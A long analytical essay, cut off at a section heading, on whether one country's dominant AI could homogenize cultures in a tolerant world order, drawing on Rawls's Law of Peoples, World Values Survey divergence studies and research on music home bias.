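# Cultural homogenization in a tolerant world dominated by one country's AI

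## A world order that tolerates every society but has one dominant AI power

Cultural homogenization is a decline in the differences between societies, such as differences in language, institutions, stories and the manners taught to children. The term does not cover variety within a society. A town that gains a dozen foreign cuisines may become more like every other town as a result. Empires have homogenized societies through conquest, forced schooling and forced conversion. Trade, film and television can do so without force, though the extent to which they have is disputed. AI systems that converse and write can also do so without force, but they are unusual because the same few systems help people in many countries draft letters, plan lessons and decide how to handle family quarrels.

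Suppose one country leads the world in AI. It is the dominant power because most other countries depend on its systems and on the firms that sell them. International rules bar every government from forcing another society to change its institutions or values, but allow all other influence. This is a formally tolerant order, and the dominant power follows its rules and does not invade or threaten anyone. Its products still reach every country. When someone asks an AI assistant for a wedding speech without mentioning a country, the assistant has to use some default, which will resemble the speeches given in some places more than others. The question is whether societies would still differ in ways that matter after two or three generations and, if they did not, whether anyone would have wronged them.

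Parts of this world order already exist. The stated purpose of the White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) is to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had picked 33 groups of companies to carry out the order. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) American commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments and customers the groups' packages, which range from hardware to finished applications. *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (Fedasiuk, 2026) calls America the world's supplier of advanced compute, the processing power AI runs on.

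The scenario is simpler than the real world. The same executive order (Federal Register, 2025) commits the United States to reducing dependence on AI "developed by our adversaries", so its lead has challengers. The United States also uses sanctions and export controls freely. The scenario deliberately excludes coercion to show how much pressure on distinct societies remains without it.

### What Rawls's peoples owe one another

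In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the best-known philosophical account of a tolerant international order, John Rawls asks what rules a liberal democracy should follow toward other societies, including those that are not liberal and do not wish to be.

The actors in Rawls's theory are peoples. A liberal people has a reasonably just democratic government that its citizens control. Its citizens share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", which may come from language, religion or, most of all, a common political past. It also has a moral character, in that it offers other peoples fair terms and keeps them even when it could profit by cheating, provided the others keep them too. Rawls contrasts peoples with states as realist theories of international politics describe them, which pursue power, wealth and prestige and may try to convert their neighbours. Peoples also have interests, which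 are to protect their territory, security, free institutions and the free culture of their civil society, and to be respected as equals. Their self-respect rests partly on their history and cultural achievements.

Rawls looks for the rules by adapting a device from his theory of justice within one society. He imagines representatives of different peoples who must agree on principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how large their own people is, how many natural resources it has, or how strong it is compared with the others. A representative who does not know whether her people is the dominant power or one of its customers has good reason to care about her people's independence.

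Rawls argues that the representatives would accept eight principles, most of them familiar from international law. Peoples are free and independent, and others must respect this. They are equal parties to the agreements that bind them. They must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, and honour human rights. They may fight only in self-defence and must observe limits on how they wage war. They must also assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. Each principle applies to peoples as they act through their governments, which matters a good deal when the influence comes from firms.

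Rawls counts "decent" peoples as members in good standing alongside liberal ones, and sets two conditions for the kind he describes. First, a decent people has no aggressive aims, and if it seeks influence abroad, it must do so in ways "compatible with the independence of other societies" that leave their religious and civil freedoms intact. Second, its law secures basic human rights, imposes real moral duties on everyone in its territory, and follows an idea of the common good that judges and officials sincerely believe in. Its members have a say through bodies that represent their groups, and officials owe dissenters a serious answer. Rawls's example is an invented Muslim country, Kazanistan. Such a society may let one religion dominate the government and bar believers of other faiths from certain offices, but it lets them practise their religion without persecution.

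The condition about influence is the closest the book comes to a general rule on the subject, but Rawls doesn't develop it. How it applies depends on what "compatible" means when nobody gives an order.

Toleration has two parts in this account. Liberal peoples refrain from using political sanctions, "military, economic, or diplomatic", to make a decent people change its ways. They also recognize that people as an equal and owe it reasons it can accept for what they do. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* emphasizes the second part, arguing that Rawls understands toleration as an attitude of respect. A government that held back its army and its sanctions, but regarded Kazanistan as backward and waited for it to change, would therefore not yet tolerate it.

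Rawls does not defend toleration in order to keep societies different. He thinks liberal democracy is the better form of government. A decent people that receives respect, he argues, is more likely to see the advantages of liberal institutions and to move toward them by its own steps, whereas contempt breeds resentment. *Beyond democracy promotion* draws the policy conclusion that Western governments should give up democracy promotion altogether and start from tolerance, which may in the long run bring more democracy anyway. So a world in which every society had become a liberal democracy would not trouble Rawls in itself. He would want to know how it got there. (He did also believe that some cultures are good in themselves, but he set that question aside and rested nothing on it.)

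Critics have mostly attacked Rawls's account from the liberal side. Allen Buchanan complained that an ethics of peoples neglects the dissenters and minorities inside them. Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, answers that a society earns respect through collective self-government, and only where dissenters and the worst-off have a voice to which rulers really respond. On his view, the diversity of the world is not by itself a moral reason to respect a society. Macedo's defence provides a standard for judging the scenario, which Rawls's own text lacks.

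On Macedo's view, any change in a society should be judged by whether its members decided on it together. A society governs itself when its parliament votes to adopt a foreign legal code. When ten million people each pick up a foreign habit from an AI assistant, their self-government is neither exercised nor violated.

Another objection is stronger in a world of shared AI than it was in 1999. Rawls had argued in his earlier work that a free society always produces many religious and moral doctrines, and that only oppression could keep everyone loyal to one. If so, it is hard to see how Kazanistan can unite around a common idea of the good without oppressing anybody. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination* replies that not every use of state power to limit difference is oppressive, that deciding which uses are requires a standard, and that choosing the liberal standard assumes every society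 must be liberal. This reply gives a decent people some room to filter what comes in from abroad. But the more doctrines its members encounter every day on their phones, the more it has to filter, and Rawls's requirement of freedom of religion and thought limits how much it can.

### Incentives, and who offers them

Coercion penalizes refusal. Among other forms of influence, an offer adds an option, an argument changes what someone believes, an attractive example changes what they want, and a default determines what they do when they have not thought about it. Rawls's ban on force and sanctions covers coercion. Offers are the borderline case, which he discusses in a short passage he presents as "a few orienting suggestions".

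Rawls writes that an organization like the United Nations should not offer a decent people incentives to become more liberal, because that would set its members against one another. A decent people may itself ask for a loan for this purpose from a body like the International Monetary Fund, which should treat the request like any other. A liberal government should not make such subsidies part of its foreign policy either, "although persons in civil society may raise private funds for that purpose", because self-determination is an important good for a people and liberal foreign policy should "not take on the appearance of being coercive". This is stricter than a ban on coercion, since it prevents governments from offering even subsidies that the recipient may freely decline.

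Macedo quotes this passage without the clause about private funds, and takes Rawls to rule out even official criticism. That reading seems too strong, since Rawls says elsewhere in the book that raising critical objections is "the right of liberal peoples". The omitted clause matters more for AI, because most AI comes from private firms.

Suppose a ministry in Kazanistan wants an AI tutor for its schools. Rawls's rules allow a firm from the dominant power to sell it one at the market price. If the firm's government lends the ministry the money on condition that the civics lessons teach equal citizenship, that is the subsidy Rawls rejects. If the government threatens to have the tutor switched off unless Kazanistan changes its constitution, that is an economic sanction. The case is harder if the government helps finance the sale without conditions because it wants its country's technology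 to spread. Rawls's wording covers subsidies meant as incentives to liberalize, and this one is meant to win a market, so it is allowed even if the lessons pass on the same liberal habits to the same students.

The American export programme sits roughly there. According to Stan, the packages the Commerce Department chose get priority in dealings between governments, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the state should play a larger part, with the administration treating the programme as economic statecraft rather than using it to approve deals that industry would make anyway.

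Rawls does not explain in the passage why private persons may do what a government may not. A plausible reason is that private donors speak only for themselves and cannot impose sanctions, and that a liberal government which stopped them would be restricting its own citizens. This reason fits a charity or a church better than it fits a firm whose systems run another country's schools and hospitals. Rawls also assumes that "large concentrations of private economic and corporate power" do not direct a liberal people's government, so his division between public and private action presupposes that the two are in fact separate.

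In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that the company saw no way to comply except to shut the models down for everyone, and that they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. It is unsettled whether the law allows such an order. The order was not a sanction in Rawls's sense, because its stated ground was a security concern and nobody was asking foreign societies to change their ways. Still, it showed foreign customers that a private supplier's government can cut them off within a day. Once a country depends on a service, a government that can withdraw it can penalize that country, and a cautious ministry may change its conduct without being threatened.

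### The letters of 1998

Rawls had a chance to consider less deliberate pressure before the book came out. In April 1998 the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs visited him to discuss the manuscript, and the two then exchanged the letters published as *Three letters on The Law of Peoples and the European Union* (2003). They were writing about the European Union, but their disagreement also applies to a world with one dominant AI power.

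Van Parijs doubted that the world comes already divided into peoples. It has over 3,000 living languages and, by his count, 212 sovereign countries. Fewer than half the inhabitants of France spoke French in 1789. Institutions make peoples, and some of the national cultures that a tolerant order protects are the product of earlier homogenization. He added that even for the survival of Europe's cultures, a broader political community would be better than small, formally independent ones facing the competitive pressure of the world market.

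Rawls replied in June that he thought much would be lost if Europe became a federal union like the United States. He saw a conflict between one large open market and nation-states that each have their own institutions, historical memories and traditions of social policy, all of which give meaning to their citizens' lives. He said the open market was the aim of the large banks and the capitalist class. He thought it would eventually lead to a civil society "awash in a meaningless consumerism of some kind", as he believed it already had in America.

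Van Parijs shared the worry but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the single European market already existed and that undoing it would cost too much. Within that market, countries acting alone must compete for capital and taxable wealth, which pushes them to cut whatever makes them less competitive, including generous social policy. He thought this "crushing pressure of the obsession with the nation's competitive position" would wear away Europe's cultural differences. A common European government could relieve the pressure, while firm rules on official languages protected each culture in its own territory. He suggested that Europe had to become more like the United States politically to avoid becoming more like it socially and culturally.

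Rawls never answered the letter. It is dated November, when the book was already at the printer's, and Van Parijs recalls in *Just Europe* that a stroke in October had ended Rawls's substantial new writing.

Neither man offered evidence, and both were guessing about the long run. Van Parijs has the stronger argument on one point, which is that formal independence does not protect a society from competition. A government that must match its rivals may vote to give up things that no foreign power could have forced it to give up. A country that hesitates to adopt the dominant power's AI while its neighbours adopt it faces the same pressure. His remedy is harder to apply to AI. Europeans could build a parliament over their common market, but foreign users of the dominant power's AI have no vote in the country that governs its makers. A regional union might get better terms from those makers than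 a small state could, but it would also have a homogenizing effect. In Van Parijs's later account, the European integration he favours requires a shared language.

### Where the rules stop

The principles in Rawls's book do not forbid what he deplored in his letter. He assumes that free and competitive trade, under fair rules, benefits every people in the longer run, and that large, wealthy economies will not try to monopolize the market or form a cartel. A single dominant supplier of AI makes the second assumption harder to maintain but does not clearly violate it, since a firm can hold most of a market by having the best product. Peoples must correct any unjustified distributive effects of their cooperation, but this requirement addresses unfair shares and does not apply to trade that makes everyone richer and more alike. The rules also set no limit on how far one people may pull ahead,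 because Rawls sees no reason to narrow the gap in average wealth between peoples once each has a working liberal or decent government.

Rawls did notice the danger, in a footnote about immigration. He writes that a people may limit immigration partly to protect its political culture, and he quotes the political theorist Michael Walzer's warning that a world without such limits would be one of "deracinated men and women". Rawls adds inside the quotation that this would also be the world of global capitalism. He defends limits on individuals crossing a border but proposes no similar limits on goods, media or services.

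A people could still keep the dominant power's AI out, since independence surely includes the right to decline a product. It would have to honour any trade agreements it had signed, accept the disadvantages of going without, and overrule those of its own members who wanted the product. The formally tolerant order protects its right to refuse, but does nothing about the competition that puts it at a disadvantage if it does. Nor does the order help if the question never comes to a vote because each person adopted the foreign assistant separately and for good reasons.

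## How to tell whether societies are staying distinct

Culture has at least six layers that can converge across societies at different speeds: goods and entertainment, language and style, customs, values, institutions, and the society's capacity to set its own course. A country whose people all use a foreign AI assistant may therefore lose its distinctness in some layers and keep it in others. For example, its cinemas may fill with foreign films while parents go on teaching their children what they always taught.

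Goods spread between societies more easily than values or tastes do. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm points out in *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* that Starbucks and Netflix now sell much the same drinks and shows in Dubai as in Iowa, yet surveys find that values have moved apart. Similarly, *Do Music Preferences Reflect Cultural Values?* (2025) cites evidence that national music preferences are diverging, even though global platforms have widened access to music.

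The case for convergence is stronger in language. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, cites an estimate that a language dies every ten days. Borrowing is also lopsided, with English supplying about 4% of Japanese words and Japanese supplying far less than 1% of English words. Some customs are converging too, as divorce rates tend to rise and birth rates to fall wherever countries modernize. Talhelm suspects that money explains why these customs converge more than values do. Higher wages and separate bank accounts make it easier to leave a marriage, but people can believe in God whatever their finances.

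Institutions that look alike can work differently. Japan built universities with laboratories, PhD students and tenure, much like American ones. But Japanese universities more often hire their own graduates as professors and tie pay more closely to seniority, so academics change jobs less. Talhelm connects this to a wider pattern found in a study of 39 cultures, where people in Japan reported the least choice in their social relationships.

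A society can set its own course if its members can decide together what to change and then carry out the decision. It can keep this capacity through large changes in every other layer, or lack it while the other layers are intact. Hong Kong has never been sovereign, yet its people have moved further from Canadians on some moral questions. The foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in 2026 kept all their customs but had no say over a service they relied on. Macedo's standard of collective self-government applies to this layer, but nearly all the statistics are about values.

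### Differences between societies and within them

Imagine two societies of 100 couples each. Custom permits only religious weddings in the first and only civil ones in the second. Then films, travel and AI assistants make both kinds familiar and respectable everywhere, and half the couples in each society prefer each kind. Every couple now has two options instead of one, and the world still has 100 religious and 100 civil weddings. But the share of religious weddings has gone from 100% in one society and zero in the other to 50% in both, so knowing which kind of wedding a couple had no longer helps you guess which society they live in.

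Variety within each society rose from zero to the maximum, and the difference between the societies vanished. This is complete cultural homogenization, even though no couple has fewer choices than before. Couples have lost only the chance to marry in a place where everybody marries the same way, and no couple can arrange that for itself.

A country can also become more distinct from its neighbours while its own minorities lose what set them apart. *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures* (Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel) compared 85 ethnolinguistic groups and found that development makes the groups inside a nation more alike. France similarly made its regions more alike by spreading the French language.

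Survey data in *On “Nationology”* partly support using national averages, even though people within a country differ widely. Individuals' values scatter around a national centre, and once researchers average them by town or region, nationality accounts for most of the variation that remains. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings explain very little more.

### Three measures of distinctness

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of national averages. Researchers put the answers to a survey question on a scale from 0 to 1, average them within each country, and calculate the standard deviation of those averages. If three countries average 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.1. If the averages move to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it doubles to 0.2, and the countries have diverged on that question.

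Measuring each country's distance from the global median shows which countries account for the spread. For each question, researchers take the gap between the country's average and the median of all countries' averages, then combine the gaps across questions. In one wave of the World Values Survey, the median score for "hard work" as a quality to teach children was 0.55 and Albania's was 0.57, which added 0.02 to Albania's distance.

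Geneticists devised the third measure, the fixation index, to describe how separate two populations are. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, apply it to culture by treating survey questions as locations in the genome and answers as gene variants:

$$F = \frac{H_T - H_g}{H_T}$$

Here $H_T$ is how often two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and $H_g$ is how often two people from the same society do. Before the change in the wedding example, $H_T$ is 1/2 and $H_g$ is 0, so the index is 1. Afterwards, both are 1/2, and the index is 0. If a third of one society and two thirds of the other chose religious weddings, $H_g$ would be 4/9 and the index about 0.11.

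The index measures how well a person's society predicts their answers, and it detects differences that averages hide. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on a widely used scale of individualism, but Brazilians vary much more in their beliefs and values than Turks do. The index can also change when the averages don't. Suppose two societies average 4 and 6 on a ten-point question, and the variance within each grows from 1 to 9. The index, calculated on the raw scores, falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the standard deviation of the means stays the same. The standard deviation is therefore closer to what cultural homogenization means here.

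Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the cultural distance between countries from the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. Canada's distance from the United States is 0.026, Britain's 0.046, Japan's 0.115, China's 0.150 and Egypt's 0.234. Regions within India differ from one another by 0.11 on average, regions within China by 0.05 and regions within the United States by only 0.01, so the United States, the country most likely to be dominant, is unusually uniform.

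Countries' distances from the United States are a poor guide to their distances from each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and about equally far from China, but they are 0.261 from each other. In a world with one dominant AI power, the other societies could therefore become much more alike without any of them coming to resemble that power. Researchers who tracked only each society's distance from that power would not detect this change.

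### Forty years of the World Values Survey

Most of the evidence on values comes from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of adults in repeated waves since 1981. The largest test of convergence, *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024), used answers up to 2022 from 406,185 people in the 76 countries surveyed in at least two waves. It included only the 40 questions about values asked in all seven waves.

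National averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. According to Talhelm, variation between countries rose by 28% across all 40. It rose by 141% on how justifiable people consider homosexuality, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on the importance of teaching children obedience. Answers diverged fastest on what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. Answers about religion and tradition did not diverge faster than others to a statistically significant degree.

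The survey added countries over the years, so a more varied sample could have produced the apparent divergence. Jackson and Medvedev checked this by repeating the analysis on countries that took part in at least three, four or five waves, and the divergence remained. It also appeared in a fixed group of 33 countries, whose values were more distinctive in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, though the 2010s did not differ significantly from the 2000s. On the questions where countries diverged most, the spread levelled off over the last three waves. Judging by their models, divergence slowed gradually without stopping at any particular point.

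Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike. The link between geographical closeness and similar values grew from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh, in standardized units. Countries with similar religions also had similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location. Politics may be part of the explanation. According to Talhelm, values in European Union countries converged between 1992 and 2011 while the gap between the Union and the rest of Europe widened. The world may be dividing into regional blocs. If so, a count of the distinct cultures that remain would indicate more homogenization than the global standard deviation does.

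Wealth was the only national characteristic that predicted how far a country stood from the global median. An index of globalization, inequality, and political rights did not predict it. The effect of wealth appeared in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries moving away from everyone else.

Disagreement within countries showed no general trend. Countries whose citizens agree with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world, whether they agree on liberal values, as in Sweden, or on different ones, as in Ghana. South Africa and India are so divided internally that their average values resemble those of many other countries.

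Jackson and Medvedev discuss two pairs of countries whose gaps changed in different ways. The figures for Australia and Pakistan come from each country's first and latest surveys, and those for Canada and Hong Kong come from about 2000 and 2020.

| Question | Countries | Earlier | Later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in children | Australia / Pakistan | 39% / 32% | 18% / 49% | 7 to 31 points |
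| Divorce can be justified (0–1) | Australia / Pakistan | 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.74 / 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Homosexuality can be justified (0–1) | Canada / Hong Kong | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Responsibility is important in children | Canada / Hong Kong | 53% / 19% | 47% / 52% | 34 to 5 points |

Both places became more tolerant of homosexuality but grew apart because Canada changed faster. In the last row, Hong Kong's figure for responsibility rose while Canada's fell over the same years, and the two nearly met. Talhelm presents this as an example of divergence, but figures that move in opposite directions can still be getting closer.

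### Modernization theory and its rivals

Modernization theory holds that economic growth, schooling, cities and technology change all societies in much the same way. Marx and Engels gave an early version of this idea in *The Communist Manifesto*, where they wrote that commerce and the world market were making national differences vanish. After the Cold War, Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy and market economies would be the final form of government, though he did not claim that cultural differences would disappear. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought development pushed societies in a common direction, but that the differences between them could persist.

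There is good evidence that societies are moving in a common direction. The Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World* describes a study by Henri Santos and colleagues, which covered 78 countries over 51 years and found that most became more individualist. Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared 18 countries in the 1990s and the 2010s and found a general shift toward the traits of rich Western countries, though its size depended on the questions used. Neither finding contradicts Jackson and Medvedev, because countries can all move in the same direction while those already ahead move faster, as with Canada and Hong Kong.

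Divergence might be temporary if countries are changing in the same way at different times. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over 40 years in two countries, but one starts 30 years after the other. The gap between them grows to 0.6 in the first 30 years, stays there for ten years while both rise, and then closes. A researcher whose data stopped at year 40 would report a sharp divergence followed by a plateau, which is roughly what the World Values Survey shows.

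The survey cannot rule out the delay theory, but some of the evidence fits it badly. Support for emancipative values has stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa as a whole for forty years, so the delay would have to be very long. Pakistan moved the other way on obedience. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, traced the paths of 40 countries through the survey's waves from about 1999 to 2023, on a map with one axis for tradition and religion and another for self-expression. They compared the distance between each country's start and end points with the total distance it travelled. Ten countries kept to a fairly straight course and four hardly moved. Six, including India, Japan and Indonesia, turned back sharply. The other 20 were too uncertain to classify. But nearly all the countries ended up closer to the secular and self-expressive corner of the map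 than they began, as the delay theory requires.

Scholars who dispute modernization theory expect differences between societies to last. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt wrote of "multiple modernities", in which societies adopt similar institutions but run them in their own ways, as Japan does with universities. Samuel Huntington predicted that contact between civilizations would make people more aware of their differences and more attached to them. Talhelm proposes that modernization can sometimes enlarge differences that poverty had kept small, because people use their new money and choices to pursue what they already valued.

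Talhelm's test case is China, where rice farming required villages to share irrigation and labour in a way that wheat farming did not. Rice and wheat provinces were about equally poor in 1982, and the rice provinces' economies have since grown slightly faster. If growth made people individualist, the rice provinces should have lost any extra collectivism they had. Instead, the correlation between rice farming and a census index of collectivism, based on measures such as three-generation households, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. Only the second figure is statistically significant, but that alone does not establish that the increase is real, and China has only about thirty provinces. The result is still evidence against the prediction that the regional difference would fade.

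Schooling is the best candidate for a force that homogenizes values. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, used the fixation index to compare the values of 268,992 people in 95 countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) More educated people had values closer to those of the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but not significantly closer to those of China, Russia or India. Neither income nor social status showed the same pattern. York University's *Globally, higher education linked to ‘WEIRD’ cultural values, York-led study finds* (2026) adds that in 70% of the countries, highly educated people were significantly closer to the United States than people with little education were. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems around the world still reflect their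 Western origins.

If schooling moves people toward Western values, it is puzzling that values diverged over decades while education spread. Schooling may move people in the same direction everywhere but further in rich countries, as *Can education change the world?* (2018) found for liberal values. Or people who already lean toward Western values may stay in school longer, in which case more schooling would change average values less than White and Muthukrishna's comparison of people with different levels of education suggests. Their study cannot separate these explanations because it does not follow anyone through school.

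People can spend wealth on whatever their culture values, but a school teaches a particular curriculum, and an AI assistant answers in particular words and with particular defaults. If Talhelm is right about wealth and Muthukrishna about schools, an assistant could both help people do more of what they already valued and expose them all to much the same advice.

### After 2022

The survey series ends at about the time ChatGPT appeared, in November 2022. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* records a last addition of Indian interviews from 2023. Jackson and Medvedev's results therefore describe a world of American films, global trade and the early internet. They show that these influences did not make values converge worldwide, which is a reason to doubt that contact alone will do so in future. But no one in their data had grown up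 consulting an AI assistant.

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and was due to run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that the study's fieldwork started in December 2025. Changes between the seventh and eighth waves will be hard to attribute to AI, because the pandemic, wars and inflation fall in the same interval. Comparing heavy and light users of AI within each country would help, though people who adopt a foreign assistant early may have had unusual values to begin with.

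AI models cannot stand in for people whom nobody has interviewed yet, although some researchers have proposed using them as respondents in surveys generally. Daryani and colleagues asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to predict how each country's population would answer ten of the survey's questions. The models placed most countries near their latest positions. But their answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the most recent one, and for countries changing steadily in one direction, they typically reproduced between 45% and 68% of the real change. They captured only four of 24 possible reversals. Simulated respondents would therefore understate the changes that researchers want to detect.

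Even a perfect eighth wave would cover only part of the question. The 40 items do not measure how people write a letter of condolence or settle a quarrel, or whether a parliament could replace the foreign system that the country's schools run on. The survey also interviews only adults, and many people form their values in childhood. A child who began writing with an AI tutor at age eight in 2024 will not be old enough to be interviewed until 2034.

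## What imported film, music and television did to local cultures

Films, records and television crossed borders for most of a century before AI assistants did, and in most places nobody was forced to watch or listen, so they are the best precedent for influence in a tolerant world. Surveys found no worldwide convergence of values in the later decades of that period, but national averages cannot separate the effect of foreign films from that of rising wages. Sales figures can show whether imports displaced local work, and a few accidents in broadcasting make it possible to see how programmes affected viewers.

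### The cultural-imperialism thesis

The cultural-imperialism thesis holds that imported media will erase local cultures. Its best-known advocate was the American communications scholar Herbert Schiller. In *Communication and Cultural Domination* (1976), Schiller described how a country's leading groups remodel its institutions to suit the most powerful members of the world system. They may do this because they find the foreign model attractive, or because they are pressured, forced or bribed. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cultural Imperialism*, Schiller believed that US communications industry leaders were working with business, the military and the government to extend the American system "spatially and ideologically".

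In *How to Read Donald Duck*, written in Chile under Salvador Allende's socialist government, Dorfman and Mattelart (1971) argued against a single product, Disney comics. In a later introduction, the art historian David Kunzle notes that Chile's most popular television channel then imported about half its material from the United States, and that American films made up 80% of those in cinemas until mid-1972.

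Dorfman and Mattelart argued that nobody in the Disney comics produces anything. The ducks chase money and fame, and distant countries exist to supply them with gold and picturesque adventures. Conflict sets the good against the bad or the lucky against the unlucky, but never one class against another. They thought the comics made Latin Americans "see ourselves as they see us", teaching a Chilean child who enjoyed the stories to look at poor countries through the eyes of rich visitors.

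The military junta that overthrew Allende in 1973 burned *How to Read Donald Duck*. Ariel Dorfman and Armand Mattelart, by then in exile, wrote that the United States had blocked credit and spare parts to Chile while letting magazines and television serials through. A formally tolerant order would forbid the blockade and the coup but still allow the magazines and serials.

Without the coercion, the thesis is that imports take most of the market, local work shrinks as a result, and audiences absorb the values in what they watch and read. Dorfman and Mattelart inferred the last claim from the comics and did not test it on readers. In Schiller's version, broadcasters and ministries also copy foreign institutions, so a country could end up with an American kind of television industry even if its viewers disliked every imported programme.

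### Music and the gravity equation

To judge whether a country dominates a market, economists need to know how much it would sell if it had no special advantage. The gravity equation provides a benchmark. It is named after Newton's law because it makes the trade between two countries depend on their sizes. Ferreira and Waldfogel (2010), in *Pop Internationalism*, apply its simplest form to music:

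$$M_{ij} = \frac{Y_i Y_j}{Y}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the sales of country i's music in country j, $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ are the two countries' GDPs, and $Y$ is world GDP. Dividing both sides by $Y_j$ gives

$$\frac{M_{ij}}{Y_j} = \frac{Y_i}{Y}$$

so country i's share of sales in country j equals i's share of world GDP, whichever country j is. The equation assumes that everyone has the same tastes and that music costs nothing to move. The United States had 38.6% of the combined GDP of the countries in the study, so American artists should have had 38.6% of sales in Austria, in Japan and at home. Austrian artists should have had 0.9% everywhere, including Austria.

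If music listening followed this equation exactly, every country would listen to the same mix, and music would be completely homogenized. So finding that a dominant country sells only what its size predicts would do little to reassure anyone worried about distinctness. Countries' listening differs to the extent that it departs from the equation, mainly through home bias, the degree to which people favour their own country's artists beyond what market size predicts.

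Ferreira and Waldfogel collected pop charts from 22 countries that together made up about 98% of the world's recorded-music market. The longest series ran from 1960 to 2007. They identified the nationality of most of the roughly 23,000 artists and estimated sales from chart positions, assuming a number-five song sold a fifth as much as the number one.

American artists had 48% of the music trade between these 22 countries in 2003–2007, about a quarter more than the US share of GDP. Sweden, Canada, Finland, Britain and New Zealand all sold more abroad than the US relative to their size. Ferreira and Waldfogel conclude that fears of American domination are misplaced for music. That is true if domination means selling more than a country's size predicts, but a very large economy's proportional share is still very large. American artists supplied over 40% of imported music in 16 of the countries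 and over a quarter in the rest.

Every country bought more of its own music than the equation predicts, but the amounts varied enormously.

| Country | Share of the 22 countries' GDP | Domestic artists' share of music sales, 2003–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.6% | 89.9% |
| Japan | 11.9% | 86.6% |
| Finland | 0.5% | 76.4% |
| Sweden | 0.9% | 58.8% |
| France | 5.7% | 48.1% |
| Germany | 7.7% | 34.2% |
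| Australia | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| Austria | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| Switzerland | 0.8% | 6.6% |

Language explains some of this. Unlike Finland, Austria, Switzerland and Australia each share a language with a much larger exporter. Across the whole sample, pairs of countries with a common language traded more than twice as much music as otherwise similar pairs without one.

Worldwide, domestic artists' share of sales fell from the early 1960s to the mid-1980s, then rose from below 50% in the 1980s to almost 70% in 2007. This rise is the study's best-known result, but it is easy to read too much into it, because the worldwide figure gives more weight to larger markets and so depends heavily on Americans listening to American artists. With countries weighted by GDP, domestic artists had about 64% of sales across all 22 countries in 2003–2007, but only about 38% across the 20 countries other than the United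 States and Japan. Japan's charts also enter the data only in the early 2000s, which raises the later average.

Home bias in music did rise, however. Ferreira and Waldfogel also estimated it with a fuller gravity model, which accounts for each country's size as well as distance and language. In the 1980s, people bought about three times as much domestic music as the model predicted they would buy from a comparable foreign country. From 2000, they bought about 13 times as much. Home bias still rose sharply when the estimate included only countries with charts going back to 1970 or earlier.

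MTV, the internet and radio quotas may each help explain why people turned to their own artists just as foreign music became easier to get. MTV began as a single American channel and from 1987 split into regional and national ones that played local acts. France, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all required radio stations to play a minimum share of domestic music, which in France has been 40% since 1996. Each of the three was associated with better results for domestic artists, though the result for MTV was imprecise. But internet use was also associated with domestic sales from five years earlier, which it could not have affected, so something else was probably raising both.

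The quotas passed that check. Ferreira and Waldfogel estimate that a 40% quota would raise domestic artists' share of sales by about four fifths, for example from 25% to 45%. I would not rely on the exact figure, since only four countries had quotas and the charts partly count radio play, which the quotas control directly.

Still, artists from countries with quotas also gained in foreign markets, where their share rose by about 39%, so the quotas seem to have created some real demand.

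Streaming then removed most of the remaining cost of trying foreign music, since a subscriber pays nothing extra for a song from abroad. In *Local Trends in Global Music Streaming* (2020), Spotify employees Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer analysed over three trillion plays on the service from 2014 to 2019. Earlier research on paid downloads had found that home bias, the preference for music from one's own country, was falling. On Spotify it rose from a factor of about 14 to between 18 and 19 in the 51 countries where the service operated throughout the period. A shared language also came to matter more. The pattern held in every age group, and for pop as well as other genres.

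Way and colleagues also found that the first people to join Spotify in a country generally listened to more American and less local music than those who joined later. Early users can therefore make a foreign technology look more homogenizing than it will be once everyone has it.

### Film and streaming video

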